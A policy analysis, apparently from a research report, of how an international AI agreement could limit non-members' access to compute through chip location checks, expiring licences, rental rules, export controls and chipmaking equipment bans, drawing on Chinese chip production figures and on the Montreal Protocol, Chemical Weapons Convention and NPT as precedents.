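A chip could also confirm its location remotely. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of the speed of light in empty space. If the answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

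200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

The division by two accounts for the return trip. An inspector who suspected a faster radio link would use the full speed of light and allow for 1,500 kilometres. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing would take at least about 45 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server over fibre.

A quick answer proves that the key is near the server, because cheaters can add delay but not remove it. A slow answer might come from a distant chip or a congested network. The servers must therefore be close to the chips, and a missing or slow answer should prompt an inspection rather than a penalty. The method can distinguish Malaysia from China but would be less reliable near a border, where a data centre on either side would give almost the same delay.

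The method depends on the key staying secret. If someone extracted it, another device in the permitted country could answer for the smuggled chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore treats better protection for the key as the main security problem. It compares the method with physical inspection, which members could begin at once but requires access to the building. Remote checks would spare owners this intrusion and could reveal only the general area where a chip is.

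Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that chip mechanisms able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, while weaker versions could be ready within months. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that estimate. A weak version could still raise costs for commercial smugglers, but it would be much less useful against a non-member with good engineers and a chip in its own laboratory.

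### Licences that expire

Location checks let members detect that a chip is missing, but the chip keeps working. With an expiring licence, the chip would hold a digital permit valid for a limited time or number of operations. It would slow down or stop unless the regulator sent a signed renewal, which a smuggler could not issue.

Unlike refusing sales, renewing fewer chips each year could shrink a state's existing stock. But the renewal mechanism would have to be inside the chips before the state bought them. Adding it later requires physical access, which a non-member would be unlikely to grant. Tens of millions of H100-equivalents have already been sold, and those outside member countries would be mostly out of reach.

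The technology is further off than a registry or an audit. A design called FlexHEG would place a secure processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the processor if someone tampers with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues list remote deactivation as a method inspectors might use, but would rely at first on people and cameras in the data centre.

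The power to renew licences is also dangerous. Whoever holds the signing key could disable another country's hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratories, and anyone who stole the key could do the same or keep smuggled chips running. A country buying such chips would want to know who could refuse a renewal and on what grounds. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to agree before chips were disabled, which protects those two countries more than any other.

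### The dispute over traceable chips

American lawmakers want to require location checks without waiting for a treaty. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act, one of the measures in the defence bill, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported advanced chips. That is enough time for the weaker kind of check, which suits a law aimed at commercial diversion. Sellers would also have had to report any chip they learned was in the wrong place or had been tampered with.

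Nvidia opposes compulsory controls built into its hardware. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any, because hackers and hostile states would try to exploit them. That December the company described optional software that lets customers monitor their own chips, including their location. The software shows that basic location reporting is feasible, but a smuggler would not install it. Reber's objection also applies much more to remote shutdown than to a location check, because the server that checks the location has no control over the chip.

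The Chinese government objects to both. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in the H20, and cited the American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor. Beijing's suspicion may have been partly a bargaining tactic, but any government would hesitate to run sensitive systems on hardware that reports to a rival. Members could reduce this fear by publishing the design of the tracking mechanism, letting buyers inspect it, and limiting it to confirming a chip's rough location. They could do less to reassure a buyer who feared a shutdown, because an expiring licence is designed to let them shut chips down.

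### Renting instead of owning

If members capped only chip ownership, a non-member could still rent chips. On MIRI's assumptions, 50,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 23 days. Renting them for that long would cost about $55 million to $83 million at the 2025 price of $2 to $3 per chip per hour, while buying them would cost about $1.5 billion.

Cloud companies have a large amount of computing to rent out. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from about 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services leaves about 16 million. Leading American developers have reserved much of that, which leaves about 9 million on the commercial market. Other customers already use a large part of this, so a non-member could rent far less than the total, but the total is about 14 times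 the median estimate for smuggling.

Scher and colleagues would still let non-members rent chips in member countries. The chips would stay in declared data centres, where inspectors could watch them through cameras, measure their power use and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work. Members could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much more data to pass between chips than running a finished model does, so slow connections would largely prevent training while still allowing finished models to run.

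Renting gives members more control than selling, because a data centre can cut off a tenant the same day, while members cannot take back a chip they have sold. Anyone in a member country who plans a training run above 10^22 FLOP has to show inspectors the code and data and get written approval from both American and Chinese representatives. If members held foreign tenants to the same rule, a non-member could hardly develop a secret method on rented chips.

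The draft does not say when members should ban such rentals, but its reasoning suggests two conditions. Members would need a ban if inspectors could no longer tell permitted work from prohibited training. They would also need one if merely running a model became dangerous, because Scher and colleagues consider dangerous inference much harder to recognise than training. In that case the ban would have to cover access to finished models as well as to chips.

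### The American rule of November 2026

American policy instead restricted renting by customer. According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore use one in Malaysia. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 to close this gap.

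The rule that took effect on 19 November mainly controls the delivery of chips instead. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. On MIRI's assumptions, that many chips would take 15 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than four years to reach 10^26. The threshold therefore allows ordinary business and modest research but rules out the largest training runs. Data centres count as one if their owners network them to work as a unit, so a company could not easily train one large model by spreading the work over several small sites.

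The rule also covers a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after it receives its chips. Centres that already served them above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. Morrison Foerster considers it contestable whether some earlier arrangements were legally what the rule claims, and data centres may challenge those claims.

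Enforcement depends on what sellers and data centres know about their customers. They have to investigate direct and indirect ownership, which is hard when a tenant rents through another company. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies identify their customers. Enforcement is also weak for chips already delivered. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, BIS confirmed in May 2026 that exporters need licences to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but it let data centres keep using chips they may have received without a licence.

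Members of an AI agreement could check customers more thoroughly, because most of the big cloud companies would be based in member countries and would already report to inspectors. Members would also have to choose a test. The American test is based on where a customer has its headquarters, so it catches harmless work by Chinese companies along with dangerous work. MIRI's test is based on what the chips are doing, which is fairer to the customer but requires inspectors in every data centre.

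### What losing rented chips would cost a developer

The first evidence of the rule's effect comes from two Chinese developers. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the company expects this interval to lengthen to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. Z.AI had hoped to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters by the end of 2026, but the new rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

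Anonymous sources made these forecasts within weeks of the rule's start, and the companies have an interest in how governments see the rule. One source also blamed part of Z.AI's delay on American companies becoming better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one.

If the forecast is right, losing rented chips would slow Moonshot by about half, and its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. That is a substantial setback for a company competing at the frontier, and it suggests that China's own chips and imported stock cannot quickly replace what its companies rent. But cutting off rentals would only delay a non-member like China, which is not enough for a treaty meant to keep it permanently below a danger level. A state with no chip industry and few chips would lose far more, since it might have nothing else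 to train on.

Developers can also adapt to chip restrictions. In the same week, Z.AI released a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs like models three or four times as large. If that holds up in use, the restrictions are giving developers a reason to find methods that need fewer chips.

### Models that anyone can download

Export controls and checks on renting do not stop a non-member from obtaining a model whose weights (its trained parameters) are already public. Chinese developers including Moonshot and Z.AI publish the weights of many of their models, so a non-member could benefit from the computing used to train them without having owned or rented it.

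Published model weights cannot be recalled, so the MIRI draft can only limit further training of models released before the agreement. Its ban on new training runs above 10^24 FLOP would keep members from publishing stronger ones. Belfield's agreement allows larger runs, so its members would have to control publication separately. He proposes that regulators approve high-risk models before release. This could control publication if regulators treated publishing the weights as more serious than offering the model online, where the developer can still refuse a user.

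American export law has moved away from controlling model weights. The Diffusion Framework put the weights of the largest unpublished models on the control list, and the November 2026 rule removed them. The framework never covered published weights. A member that enforced every limit on chips but let its companies publish their best models would give non-members much of what the limits were meant to withhold.

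## Would states that are shut out build their own chips?

A non-member that cannot buy, smuggle or rent enough AI chips could try to make them. China has done more to make its own chips under export controls than any other state, so most of the evidence comes from there. Chinese companies already produce hundreds of thousands of AI chips, but they depend on foreign machines and, for much of their output, on foreign memory.

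### What China makes in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents in Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that China produces, which would put the national total near 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

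That is very little compared with Nvidia's output, but it is 22 times what the Diffusion Framework would have let a middle-tier country buy in three years. At the speed MIRI assumes, the chips China makes in one year could perform 10^28 FLOP in 105 days, which is about ten times the largest training compute estimate for any existing model. Real training runs on these chips would take longer. Even so, members could keep China well behind by refusing to sell it chips, but they could no longer hold it below a fixed danger level that way alone.

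Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, half as many as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. On 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend, and Epoch AI expects the gap to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027. Tom's Hardware rates one version of the 950 more highly, between an H100 and an H200. The ratings may differ because they use different number formats, since the 950 matches the H100's 8-bit speed only on 4-bit numbers. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that the previous Ascend, the 910C, performed 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

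Huawei's software is a further handicap. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 of them, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, but draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. A government with plenty of electricity and no need to make a profit could accept the extra power use.

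### Yields and memory

SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's new processors, has to discard many of the large chips it produces. Tom's Hardware reported that about four in five of the AI chips it makes for Cambricon, another Chinese designer, fall short of their specifications. Large chips suffer most, since a single defect can ruin one. If defects occur at random, the share of good chips is

e^(−D × A),

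where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the chip's area. For illustration, Epoch AI supposes that 70% of Huawei's phone processors, which measure 137 square millimetres, come out well. At the same defect rate, 18% would be good at 665 square millimetres, the size of each of the two processors in a 910C, and 35% at 400, their size in the 950. By shrinking them, Huawei would get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer. SMIC's real yields are secret.

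SMIC can also make up for poor yields by processing more wafers. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively put its advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites sources who put national output below 20,000 in February, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years and another 500,000 by 2030. The estimates for 2026 are too far apart to reconcile. Epoch AI sees memory as the tighter limit for now, because Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its processors.

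The composition of Huawei's 2026 output shows how it has worked around the shortage. The last column follows from the chips' speeds.

| Chip | Number | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that China can make | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

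More than two-fifths of the computing power depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of it in late 2024, just before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. The Chinese memory maker CXMT should then take over. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named its supplier. The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high.

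If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million, still less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### The machines that China still imports

Chinese fabs cannot buy EUV machines, so they print their best chips with an older kind, immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These put a thin film of water between the lens and the wafer to focus the light more sharply. A fab can get finer patterns by exposing the same layer of the chip several times, and SMIC reaches 7 nanometres this way. Lee (2026) explains in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that the extra steps cause more alignment errors and defects.

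Most of these machines come from ASML. China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, and can still buy one immersion model capable of 7-nanometre production. China therefore makes almost no advanced AI chips by the strict test of domestic supply, which excludes chips made with members' equipment or parts.

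Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, has now started producing immersion DUV machines, according to Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. It had delivered the first five to fabs for testing by the end of July, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), and plans about 20 for 2027. By comparison, ASML expects to ship 130 in 2026. The Chinese machines target 28-nanometre chips and still contain some critical Japanese parts.

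EUV is much further off. A team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype in early 2025, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in Engadget's *China reportedly has a prototype EUV machine built by ex-ASML employees*. It generates EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government aims to make chips with it in 2028, though some experts thought 2030 more likely. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate 15-watt light source in October 2026. ASML needed about 250 watts before chipmakers could use its machines for mass production. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that such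 announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its dates on ASML's history. The industry took 30 years to get from its first DUV research machine, in 1988, to commercial 7-nanometre production in 2018. China's main programme began in 2002, so the same pace would put it at that stage in 2032. A second method matches current Chinese machines to old ASML models and gives 2033 to 2036 for DUV and 2037 to 2039 for EUV. The investment bank UBS is more optimistic about DUV, expecting high-volume Chinese production of immersion machines in two to five years, but it expects no EUV machine within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

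After the July news, *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) presented the AI Futures Project's month-old forecast as an embarrassment. That was mostly unfair, because the forecast is about machines that can make 7-nanometre chips on a commercial scale, and the machines in the July news cannot yet do that. But the history of one company, ASML, is weak evidence for a forecast. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked for ASML, have hired some of its former staff and take its machines apart to study them. They also have AI tools that ASML lacked, and the forecasters say the effect of these tools is a large source of uncertainty.

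Belfield judged in 2024 that Chinese self-sufficiency was years, if not decades, away. That still looks right for chipmaking machines. But a country can make many chips before it is self-sufficient, as long as it keeps its existing foreign machines working.

### What the controls caused

China was trying to make its own chipmaking machines long before the American controls. In 2002 the state set up a research effort on DUV machines around the company SMEE. It renewed the effort in 2008 and made EUV a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. These programmes achieved little. SMEE built a prototype for 90-nanometre chips in 2011 and has sold hardly any machines since. A Chinese chip executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to use a Chinese lithography machine in its fab. Chipmakers could buy ASML's machines, and using a worse one would have meant making fewer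 good chips.

American controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers. The memory maker YMTC got about half of its equipment from the United States before American restrictions hit it in 2022. TrendForce reports that YMTC is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until the United States cut it off in 2020. It then put its engineers and money into domestic equipment. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James 2026) finds that Chinese companies have become strong in etching and depositing material on wafers, but lag far behind in lithography.

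China has since put money into making its own chips. The third phase of the Big Fund, its national chip fund, has $48 billion to invest, and lithography is an explicit target. Goldman Sachs expects Chinese fabs to spend about $44 billion on equipment in 2026 and $61 billion in 2028. Those figures include private money and purchases of foreign machines, so they overstate the state's effort to replace imports. Some of this spending would have happened anyway under the earlier plans.

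Good evidence also supports the opposite reading, that controls slow China down. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a phone processor made with SMIC's best process and compared it with one made with TSMC's N6, a process of similar density. TSMC could use any Western equipment, while SMIC had to do without EUV. SMIC matched the density, but its process was more expensive, more complex and less mature. TSMC had N6 in production in 2020, about five years before SMIC's equivalent appeared in phones. The controls don't account for all of that delay, since SMIC was already behind.

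*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) used patent citations to measure how far American and Chinese research had separated in each field. Greater separation was associated with more patents from Chinese firms, but also with lower productivity and lower company values. This suggests that patent counts are a poor guide to whether a country has successfully replaced foreign technology. The data cover the first two decades of the century, before the 2022 export controls, and the correlation does not show that separation caused these changes.

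Crosignani, Han and colleagues, in *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), studied American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some the controls did not cover, and lost about $130 billion in market value. Even Chinese firms outside the controls therefore had reason to find other suppliers. But the study examines the American companies and doesn't show whether the replacement suppliers were any good.

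The evidence suggests that controls speed up the switch to local tools where local companies already have a nearly adequate product, as in etching. Where those companies are a decade or more behind, as in EUV lithography, controls mainly deprive chipmakers of tools they cannot replace.

### Banning chips, or chips and equipment

If members stop selling chips to a non-member but keep selling it chipmaking machines, they give it a stronger reason to replace their chips with its own and supply the equipment to do so. Its developers have to buy local chips even if these are worse, and the sales pay for better ones. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes a protected home market as one of China's two structural advantages, since steady demand lets companies cut costs and fund research.

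| | Members sell chips | Members refuse chips |
|---|---|---|
| Members sell equipment | Little reason to build, good means | Strong reason to build, good means |
| Members refuse equipment | Little reason to build, poor means | Strong reason to build, poor means until local toolmakers catch up |

Members would delay a non-member's chip industry longest by selling it chips but refusing to sell it the machines for making them. But they can't sell it chips if they are withholding them to make it join the agreement. They have to refuse both, as Belfield and MIRI propose, and accept that the non-member will try to build its own chips.

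China's case also complicates the left-hand column. When the United States offered H200s in 2026, Beijing let in only a few, and Tom's Hardware describes pressure on domestic suppliers to meet up to 80% of demand. A government that has decided to build its own chip industry can keep foreign chips out, so offering to sell it more may do little to weaken its reason to build.

Refusing to sell chipmaking equipment also creates a captive market for domestic toolmakers, and it pushes engineers towards technology that members haven't controlled. Huawei plans to stack processors on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit in more transistors without better lithography. The bonding machines this requires are mostly free of export controls. At Besi, a Dutch company that makes them, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter.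 Huawei's first AI chip to use the method is not due until 2030, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack more advanced processors two years earlier.

Members could have a faster effect by refusing to service machines that a non-member already owns. A ban on new machines only stops SMIC's output from growing, but without spare parts and repairs its output would fall over time. The Match Act, one of the measures in the American defence bill, would also cover servicing and technical help. But Chinese fabs would then have a strong reason to make Aishengna's machines work, and Chinese lithography has most lacked fabs willing to test and debug its machines.

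### Why using a chokepoint can weaken it

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger set out the general problem in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024). A dominant supplier has power over a country because the country would lose a lot if supplies stopped. The country's government can foresee this and subsidise a local industry or a second supplier before any threat comes, paying more for its goods in exchange for being harder to coerce. Each government that does so takes business away from the dominant supplier and reduces its economies of scale, which gives other countries less reason to stay with it. The result can be more fragmentation than the countries would have chosen together.

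The authors also find that power rises steeply as a supplier approaches complete control. A standard formula from trade economics shows why. If members supply a share s of the chips a country buys, by value, losing them multiplies its cost of computing by

(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1)),

where σ measures how easily other chips can replace the members'. With σ = 5, a country that gets 98% of its chips from members would see its costs rise 2.7-fold. At 80% they would rise 1.5-fold, and at 50% only 1.2-fold. A second supplier with a fifth of the market would therefore remove most of the members' leverage, long before it matched them in quality or volume.

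The formula assumes that the other supplier can increase production at the same cost when members cut the country off. That is false for AI chips at present, because Huawei is short of memory and Aishengna makes five machines a year. Members would therefore keep more power than the formula implies until those limits ease, so the theory is a better guide to the 2030s than to 2027.

It also suggests how members could slow the search for alternatives. Governments insure themselves against demands they cannot predict, so published rules and a firm deadline for readmission would make joining look less risky than subsidizing domestic chips for years. But governments have already invested in response to changing American policy, and a fab built as insurance keeps producing after the danger has passed.

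### India, Russia and the Gulf states

Other outsiders would start far behind China. Lithography machines alone are very hard to build. ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers, and an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. If a country began work on DUV machines in 2027 and took as long as the global industry did, it would reach 7-nanometre production in about 2057. It could save time by copying, hiring foreign engineers and using AI, but it would have to save two decades to reach that point within the period most plans cover.

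India has many chip designers, but its first big fab, which Tata is building in Gujarat with Taiwan's Powerchip, is designed for 28-nanometre and older chips. The fab depends on foreign machines, so members of the agreement could stop it from expanding. Russia is already under heavy export controls, and in 2025 its engineers completed a lithography machine for 350-nanometre chips, a size the leading companies reached in the mid-1990s.

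The Gulf states have the money, but that has not been enough. Abu Dhabi's state investor Mubadala owned GlobalFoundries, then one of the world's largest contract chipmakers, when the company gave up on 7-nanometre chips in 2018 because of the cost. A Gulf state outside an agreement would also lack GlobalFoundries' freedom to buy all the machines it wanted, and would have to recruit most of its engineers from member countries.

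An outsider might do better with older technology if the cap were small. Google's first TPU, from 2015, was a 28-nanometre chip that performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so about 22 of them equal one H100 on paper. Matching 3,200 H100s would take about 69,000, which a large fab could make from fewer than 1,000 wafers. This comparison overstates the old chip's usefulness, because it could run models but not train them and had very slow memory. A training chip on the same process would be slower and would need far more electricity and much faster links. Still, the possibility of using older technology explains why MIRI's draft controls everything from 28 nanometres down. If members controlled only the best machines, a determined state could still get past a very low cap, though inefficiently.

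### China inside the agreement, or outside it

If China joined, no outsider could buy a complete set of modern chipmaking machines, and developing its own would take decades by any estimate based on past experience. Better algorithms would make a fixed cap on chip stocks obsolete within a few years, long before an outsider had finished. China itself would be a greater risk to members, because it could withdraw and keep its factories and engineers, whatever the treaty required it to disable before leaving.

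If China stayed out, its own shortage of AI chips would at first limit what it could sell to others. Huawei was not exporting AI chips in December 2025 and was unlikely to start before it had met demand at home, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), though David Sacks, then a White House adviser, had claimed that China was already exporting Huawei chips to the Global South. AI Frontiers also cited analysts who expected Huawei's production to fall in 2026 without new imports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But production nearly doubled, by Epoch AI's estimate, partly because Huawei designed a chip that did not need HBM, so members should not count on the shortage lasting.

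China also wouldn't need a surplus of chips to undermine a cap on another state. At its 2026 rate, Huawei makes 50,000 H100-equivalents in three weeks and 3,200 in a day and a half. Chinese developers would hardly notice a sale of 3,200, and Beijing might approve it to win an ally or a long-term customer. The buyer would get weaker chips with difficult software and would still depend on a foreign supplier, but for a state facing complete exclusion, that could be worthwhile. An agreement without China would therefore need at least an understanding with Beijing about its chip exports, even if Beijing accepted no limits on its own AI.

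## Did earlier treaties that cut off outsiders bring them in?

Three treaties have restricted trade with states outside them: the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the NPT. Nearly every country has joined all three. This is weak evidence that the restrictions worked, because countries also joined for money, security or reputation, and many joined before the restrictions took full effect. CoCom, the Western embargo that O'Keefe takes as a model for AI export controls, lasted more than forty years, and for most of that time its targets had no way to join.

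### Ozone-depleting gases

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, and halons, used to put out fires. Both damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. A country outside the treaty would have benefited from the ozone layer's recovery without limiting these chemicals itself, and its factories could have taken over the business that members gave up. Belfield's "compute haven" would exploit an AI agreement in the same way.

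Article 4 removed most of that advantage. The amended text, published as *Article 4* on the United Nations Environment Programme's website, required members to stop importing the original list of CFCs and halons from non-members in 1990, and to stop exporting them to non-members in 1993. Members also had to ban imports from non-members of products that contained the gases, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They could not give new subsidies, credit or insurance for exports to non-members of equipment for making the gases, but technology for recycling or replacing the gases was exempt.

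An outsider therefore lost customers as well as suppliers. The treaty could take effect only after countries with at least two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so members made up most of the market from the start. The designs for an AI agreement rely mainly on withholding supply. Only MIRI's proposed ban on importing AI services would also take customers away from a non-member.

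Members tightened the rules over time. In the 1987 text, also published by UNEP, the export ban covered only developing-country members, and later amendments extended it to all members. The amendments also treated a state as an outsider for any gas whose limits it had not accepted, so a member that refused a new amendment risked losing its trade in the newly controlled gases. An AI agreement that lowered its training threshold could likewise withhold the newest chips from any member that rejected the lower figure.

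Article 4 also told members to consider banning goods made with the gases but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Members decided in 1993 that this was not feasible, because customs officers could not tell which boards had been cleaned that way. A ban on AI services would face a similar problem, because inspectors could not tell from a model's answers which chips trained it.

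A country could avoid the trade bans without joining if it had submitted its data and the members' meeting found that it fully complied with the limits. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* appears in a list of such decisions, one of which applied the exemption to Colombia. A government that disliked the treaty for political reasons could therefore refuse to sign and still keep its trade by phasing out the gases.

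About two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it. The timing suggests that the trade bans persuaded some exporters to join. South Korea, which sold refrigerators and cars abroad, joined in February 1992, before members began to refuse products containing CFCs. But China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members had agreed to pay developing countries' costs through a special fund. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply, and chemical companies were already bringing substitutes to market. Because the fund and the substitutes made joining cheaper, it is hard to say whether they mattered more than the bans.

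### Chemicals for weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. It prohibits chemical weapons and sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to their military danger and their usefulness to industry. The restrictions on sales to non-members differ for each:

- Schedule 1 includes finished weapons such as sarin. Members may transfer these chemicals only to one another, in small amounts, for research, medicine or protection.
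- Schedule 2 includes ingredients with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which goes into both inks and mustard gas. Members could sell these to outsiders for three years if they obtained a certificate of peaceful use. Since April 2000 they have had to stop the trade.
- Schedule 3 includes chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics. Members may still sell these to outsiders whose governments certify that the use is peaceful and that nobody will re-export them.

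This grading answers part of O'Keefe's concern that AI chips have many harmless uses. Members could refuse to sell the fastest chips and require a certificate for slower ones. But a certificate is weak protection against a government willing to lie.

The Chemical Weapons Convention had 87 members when it took effect in 1997 and now has more than 190. Its trade rules influenced at least one important decision to join. During the American ratification debate that year, the chemical industry warned that staying out could cost it up to $600 million a year in exports. It lobbied the Senate, which approved the treaty days before it took effect. However, the industry had an interest in giving a high estimate, and the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so joining required it to give up little more.

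The trade rules had much less effect on states that wanted the weapons or feared a neighbour. Egypt and North Korea have stayed out, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Syria joined in 2013, thirteen years after the Schedule 2 ban began. At the time, the United States was threatening air strikes over a sarin attack near Damascus, and Russia was pressing Syria to join. Inspectors later concluded that Syria's declaration was incomplete and that its forces had used chemical weapons again.

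### Nuclear supply

The NPT banned nuclear supply without IAEA safeguards, but for the treaty's first two decades, a buyer outside it usually had to accept inspection only of what it had bought. It could therefore run an inspected reactor in one place and a secret one elsewhere.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group closed that gap in 1992 by making sales conditional on inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities. Its guidelines now allow supply without an agreement to such inspections only in exceptional cases, when an existing plant needs it to operate safely, and they exempt contracts made by 3 April 1992. About 140 states had joined the NPT before this stricter rule, so fear of losing supply under it cannot explain why they joined.

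Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, argues in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that many states gave up little by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because they had no plans for a bomb and wanted assurance that their neighbours would not build one. When he wrote in 2014, the only non-members were India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and newly independent South Sudan. Of nine members known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work, he counted seven that gave it up well before they had a weapon. He lists North Korea as a non-member, although it had also done such work while it was still a member.

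**India** started its nuclear program before suppliers coordinated. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Eliza Gheorghe (2019) describes how Indian officials told each supplier just enough about rival offers to get it to improve its own. Britain supplied the design of a research reactor in 1955. Canada then supplied a larger reactor, and the United States provided ten tons of heavy water to run it. An American company helped design a plant to extract plutonium from used fuel. India refused to sign the NPT, and in May 1974 it tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from this equipment.

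Canada then ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the United States later stopped supplying fuel. India went on building reactors of the Canadian type on its own and tested more weapons in 1998. But exclusion left it short of uranium, and by the mid-2000s the shortage kept many of its reactors well below full power. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, exempted India from its rule. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection and repeated its promise not to test, but it kept its weapons and remained outside the NPT.

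After thirty-four years of restrictions, India accepted partial inspection, and the suppliers gave up their main demand. The United States wanted India as a partner, and foreign companies wanted access to its market. A large country outside an AI agreement could also wait for the members' priorities to change.

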